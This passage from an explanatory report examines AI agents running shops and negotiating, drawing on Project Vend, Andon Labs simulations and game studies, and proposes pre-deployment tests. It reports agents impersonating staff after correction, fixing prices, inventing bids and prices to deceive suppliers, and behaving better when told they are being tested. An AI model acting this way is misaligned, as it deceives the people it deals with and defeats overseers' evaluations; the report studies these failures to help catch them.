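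The model did respond to customers: it began selling metal cubes and started a pre-order service at their suggestion, and it often gave discounts to those who asked. It responded much less to its own earnings. It sold the metal cubes at a loss, passed up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that sold online for $15, and only once raised a price because of high demand.

Anthropic suspects that Claude's training as a helpful assistant made it too willing to grant requests. Poor memory is another possible cause. The shop's full history was too long for the model's prompt, so the model relied on its own notes and may have lost track of its decision to end discounts.

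### What improved in the second phase

A later report, Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), covers the second phase, in which Claude Sonnet 4 and then Sonnet 4.5 ran the shop and new branches in New York and London. Anthropic added customer records, let the model see what each item had cost, and gave it a supervisor, another Claude agent called Seymour Cash. By the end of the phase, the business rarely had a week with a negative profit margin.

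After the supervisor arrived, the number of discounts fell by about 80 per cent and the number of free items by half. But refunds tripled and store credits doubled, so some of the generosity shifted to those instead. The supervisor refused more than a hundred requests for lenient treatment of customers and approved about eight times as many. Anthropic notes that the supervisor ran on the same underlying model as the shopkeeper and shared many of its weaknesses. Employees had also begun to tire of asking for deals, so the drop in discounts is weak evidence that the model had become better at refusing.

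According to Anthropic, one of the most effective changes was requiring the model to check prices and delivery times with its research tools before quoting them for a new product. People had learned from the shop's mistakes and written the lesson into the model's instructions, so the improvement doesn't show that the model had learned from its own experience.

Andon Labs has since put agents in charge of stores and cafés (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*). One agent, Mona, manages a café in Stockholm where people make the coffee (Brooks, 2026, *The barista is human*). Mona posed as an Andon Labs employee in emails to the alcohol licensing department. After Andon Labs told it to stop, it did the same under another colleague's name (PYMNTS, *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*).

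Mona may have taken the correction to apply only to the first name. It responded just as narrowly when staff told it that the café had no stove, so they couldn't cook the 120 eggs Mona had ordered. It suggested using the high-speed oven until staff pointed out that the eggs would probably explode, according to an account quoted by Willison (2026) in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*.

### Agents that buy and negotiate for users

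Companies now offer assistants that help individual users shop. Perplexity's makes purchases for its users, and Amazon's Rufus has hundreds of millions of active customers, according to *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*.

Each user may buy from a seller only once, but the seller may deal with the same model acting for thousands of users. The seller could try different claims and offers until one worked and then use it on every later customer, much as the attacking programs found weaknesses in a fixed copy of KataGo. The model would learn nothing from these encounters unless its developer retrained it or software passed information between users' agents.

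There seems to be no published evidence on how consumer agents treat a seller they meet again. The closest experiment is Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), in which Claude agents bought and sold belongings for 69 employees over one week. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees then exchanged the goods. But with 2,346 possible pairs of agents, random pairing would have produced only about seven deals between agents that had already traded with each other. Anthropic did not report whether earlier deals affected later ones.

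Online businesses run by agents have too few customers to show whether the agents respond to outcomes. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* lists fifteen businesses that agents devised and run with real money. Together they have made twelve sales. Ten have made none, and all fifteen have lost money.

### Being exploited in the same way again

This harm has occurred in actual use. Claudius kept giving discounts to people who asked for them, even after agreeing that it should stop.

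Newer models can respond quickly when the damage is sudden and its cause is obvious. In Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation by Andon Labs, several models run competing vending machines at the same location for a year and can email each other. One game in July 2026 included OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. All three paid $1.50 for a drink (Сизов, 2026, *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом*). GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price of $2.15, waited until the others had agreed, and then charged $2.14.

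The cut reduced its profit per drink from 65 to 64 cents, while Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight. Opus 5 accused it of manipulation the next day and later matched the lower price. GPT-5.6 Sol then asked the simulated management to penalise Opus 5 for breaking the agreement.

GPT-5.6 Sol finished with about $7,400, Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 with about $3,200, according to TechFeed. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) puts Opus 5 first with $11,182, its average when it ran a machine without competitors.

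Claudius's losses were harder to notice than an overnight collapse in sales, because each discount cost little and pleased a customer, and the total appeared only in the accounts.

### Failing to restore cooperation after a mistake

The main evidence for this harm comes from games. Akata and colleagues found that GPT-4 never cooperated again after its partner defected once, unless they told it that the other player sometimes made mistakes. A purchasing agent that behaved this way would stop buying from a reliable supplier after one late delivery.

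The office shop provides one brief example from actual use, in which the agent made the mistake. Claudius referred to a conversation about restocking with a nonexistent Sarah at Andon Labs. When a real Andon Labs employee corrected it, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service. By the next day, it was also claiming to be a person who would make deliveries in a blue blazer. It returned to normal after inventing a meeting in which Anthropic's security team told it the episode was an April Fool's joke. Anthropic could not fully explain how Claudius recovered, so this is poor evidence that the agent could repair a working relationship.

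### Missing a change in the other side

There is no clear record of fixed play causing harm in deployed agents. Experiments with repeated games give some reason to expect it, because Llama 3.1 70B updated its beliefs about its opponent less and less in response to new moves as the rounds went on.

A related problem arose in Vending-Bench 2, in which a model runs a simulated vending machine for a year, starting with $500. According to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 recognised the test and remembered details of the paper describing it. It suspected a set-up when a supplier went out of business, and it treated customers' complaints as test questions. Its orders were too small to get wholesale prices, and it ranked twelfth.

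The agent's suspicions were partly right, because suppliers in this simulation cheat and go out of business by design. But a shop whose supplier closes needs another one, even if the closure was staged. An agent that treats every change as part of a test could notice a change and still respond badly to it.

### Behaving differently after a model upgrade

Affonso had already found large differences between model versions in games. Anthropic changed the office shop's model, tools and instructions during the same period, so the shop's results don't isolate the effect of a model upgrade. Andon Labs' simulations provide clearer evidence. The table combines results from Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* and *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). The entry on Opus 5's false bids comes from TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows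 Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026).

| Anthropic model | Tested in 2026 | Price-fixing with competitors | Deceiving suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May | Some, but less than earlier models | None found |
| Claude Fable 5 | June | In 9 of 12 runs | Claimed a false competing offer |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | In all 6 arena games | Invented competing bids |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September | None | Invented past prices |

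The counts are not directly comparable, because Fable 5's twelve runs came from other business simulations at Andon Labs. Even so, a company that adopted each release in turn would have seen its agent's conduct towards suppliers and competitors change several times in four months. Opus 5.5 considered price-fixing about thirty times and rejected it every time, but it lied to suppliers. In one email it claimed that its previous distributor's prices were about 21% lower than those it had really paid. A regular supplier might accept such a claim once, then trust the buyer less after discovering the truth.

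Switching to a cheaper model carries the same risk. GPT-6 Sol earned 93 per cent as much as GPT-6 Astra in the simulation, for about an eighth of the running cost. Andon Labs never saw Astra lie, but Sol lied to suppliers and kept goods they had forgotten to charge for. The models might behave differently in a real business with supervision, because here they were playing for the highest bank balance and the management never intervened in the July arena game.

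Users may not notice such a change. In two extra markets in Project Deal, Anthropic randomly assigned each employee either Claude Opus 4.5 or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more than Haiku did and bought it for $2.45 less, against a median price of $12. Employees rated the two models' deals almost equally fair, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a seven-point scale. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on its prices, so the choice of model mattered more than this instruction.

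Switching models can also change what users buy. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* cites an experiment with shopping agents in which the Fitbit Inspire fitness tracker received 45 per cent of purchases under Claude Sonnet 4 and 6 per cent under GPT-5.1. A seller who had adjusted its offers to one model could lose most of its sales when users switched to another.

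### A test before deployment

A company can look for all four problems before it deploys an agent. The test should resemble the agent's real work. For an agent that orders stock, it could use scripted suppliers like these:

| Supplier's script | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|
| Always delivers on the agreed terms | The agent drops the supplier without a better offer |
| Adds a charge that nobody agreed to on every invoice | The agent pays the charge again after someone has pointed it out |
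| Delivers late once, apologises, and is then reliable | Ten orders later, the agent still avoids the supplier |
| Delivers quickly after prompt payment and slowly after late payment | The agent keeps paying late although the delays cost it more |
| Is reliable for twenty orders, then starts to overcharge | Five orders later, the agent has neither objected nor looked elsewhere |

The company should set the limits before it sees any results, based on how much it can afford to lose. If an order contains 100 cans and the supplier overcharges by 10 cents a can, the company loses $50 over five orders. The last script also needs a comparison run in which the supplier never changes its behavior. Otherwise an agent that switches suppliers at random would appear to have noticed the overcharging.

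The agent should also earn more across all the suppliers than any single policy that ignores what they do. In the earlier example, where half the opponents played tit-for-tat and half always defected, always cooperating averaged 15 points. An agent that earned no more than that would have gained nothing from observing its opponents.

A test needs many runs, because an agent that fails one time in ten has a 59 per cent chance of passing five in a row but only a 4 per cent chance of passing thirty. Some runs must also be long. Claudius announced the end of discounts and brought them back within days, so a test that stopped the next morning would have missed the failure. The history should become too long to fit in the model's prompt, so that the agent has to rely on its notes as it would in use.

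Long runs can be expensive. One simulated year of Vending-Bench 2 costs $476 with Opus 5.5 and $104 with GPT-6 Sol, so thirty runs would cost $14,280 with Opus 5.5 or $3,120 with GPT-6 Sol. Most companies would probably do better with many short runs and a few long ones.

The company should then repeat the short runs with different supplier names, a different order of options and a different layout of the history. If a change like this turns a pass into a failure, the agent has failed, because its behaviour depends on details that have nothing to do with the supplier.

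The whole test should be repeated after every change of model, with the old and new versions run against the same scripts. The new version fails if it exceeds any of the original limits. Even within those limits, a large change in how often the agent forgives, objects or switches supplier needs a person's approval. With thirty runs of each version, chance alone can produce a difference of about 25 percentage points when the rates are near one half, so detecting smaller changes takes more runs.

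Some models behave better when they know they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task it could complete by cheating. The model cheated in 34 per cent of runs, but in only 7 per cent when the prompt began with a sentence stating that the task was part of a benchmark. For Fable 5.1, the figures were 57 and 53 per cent. The result is tentative and comes from a single task that was not a repeated game. A company could run its own test with and without such a sentence. If the agent behaves differently, passing the test is weak evidence of how it will act once deployed, so the company needs to keep checking its real transactions.

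### Rules that should not bend

The agent should act the same way on some matters whatever its partners do. It should not fix prices, pose as someone else or exceed its spending limit, however good the offer or persistent the request. Opus 5.5 correctly followed this kind of unconditional strategy when it refused to collude about thirty times.

To test these rules, scripted partners should offer money, claim authority, invent emergencies and repeat their requests over many rounds. An agent should fail if it breaks a rule even once. The partners should also ask for variations on a forbidden act, since Mona stopped using one colleague's name and then used another's.

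Telling a second agent to enforce a rule may not be enough. Seymour Cash, the second agent, told Claudius not to price anything below a 50 per cent margin, but approved most of Claudius's requests for leniency. A limit in the software is safer, such as Anthropic's decision never to give Claudius access to a payment system. Claudius had to go through a person before buying anything, even when a customer had persuaded it to place an order.
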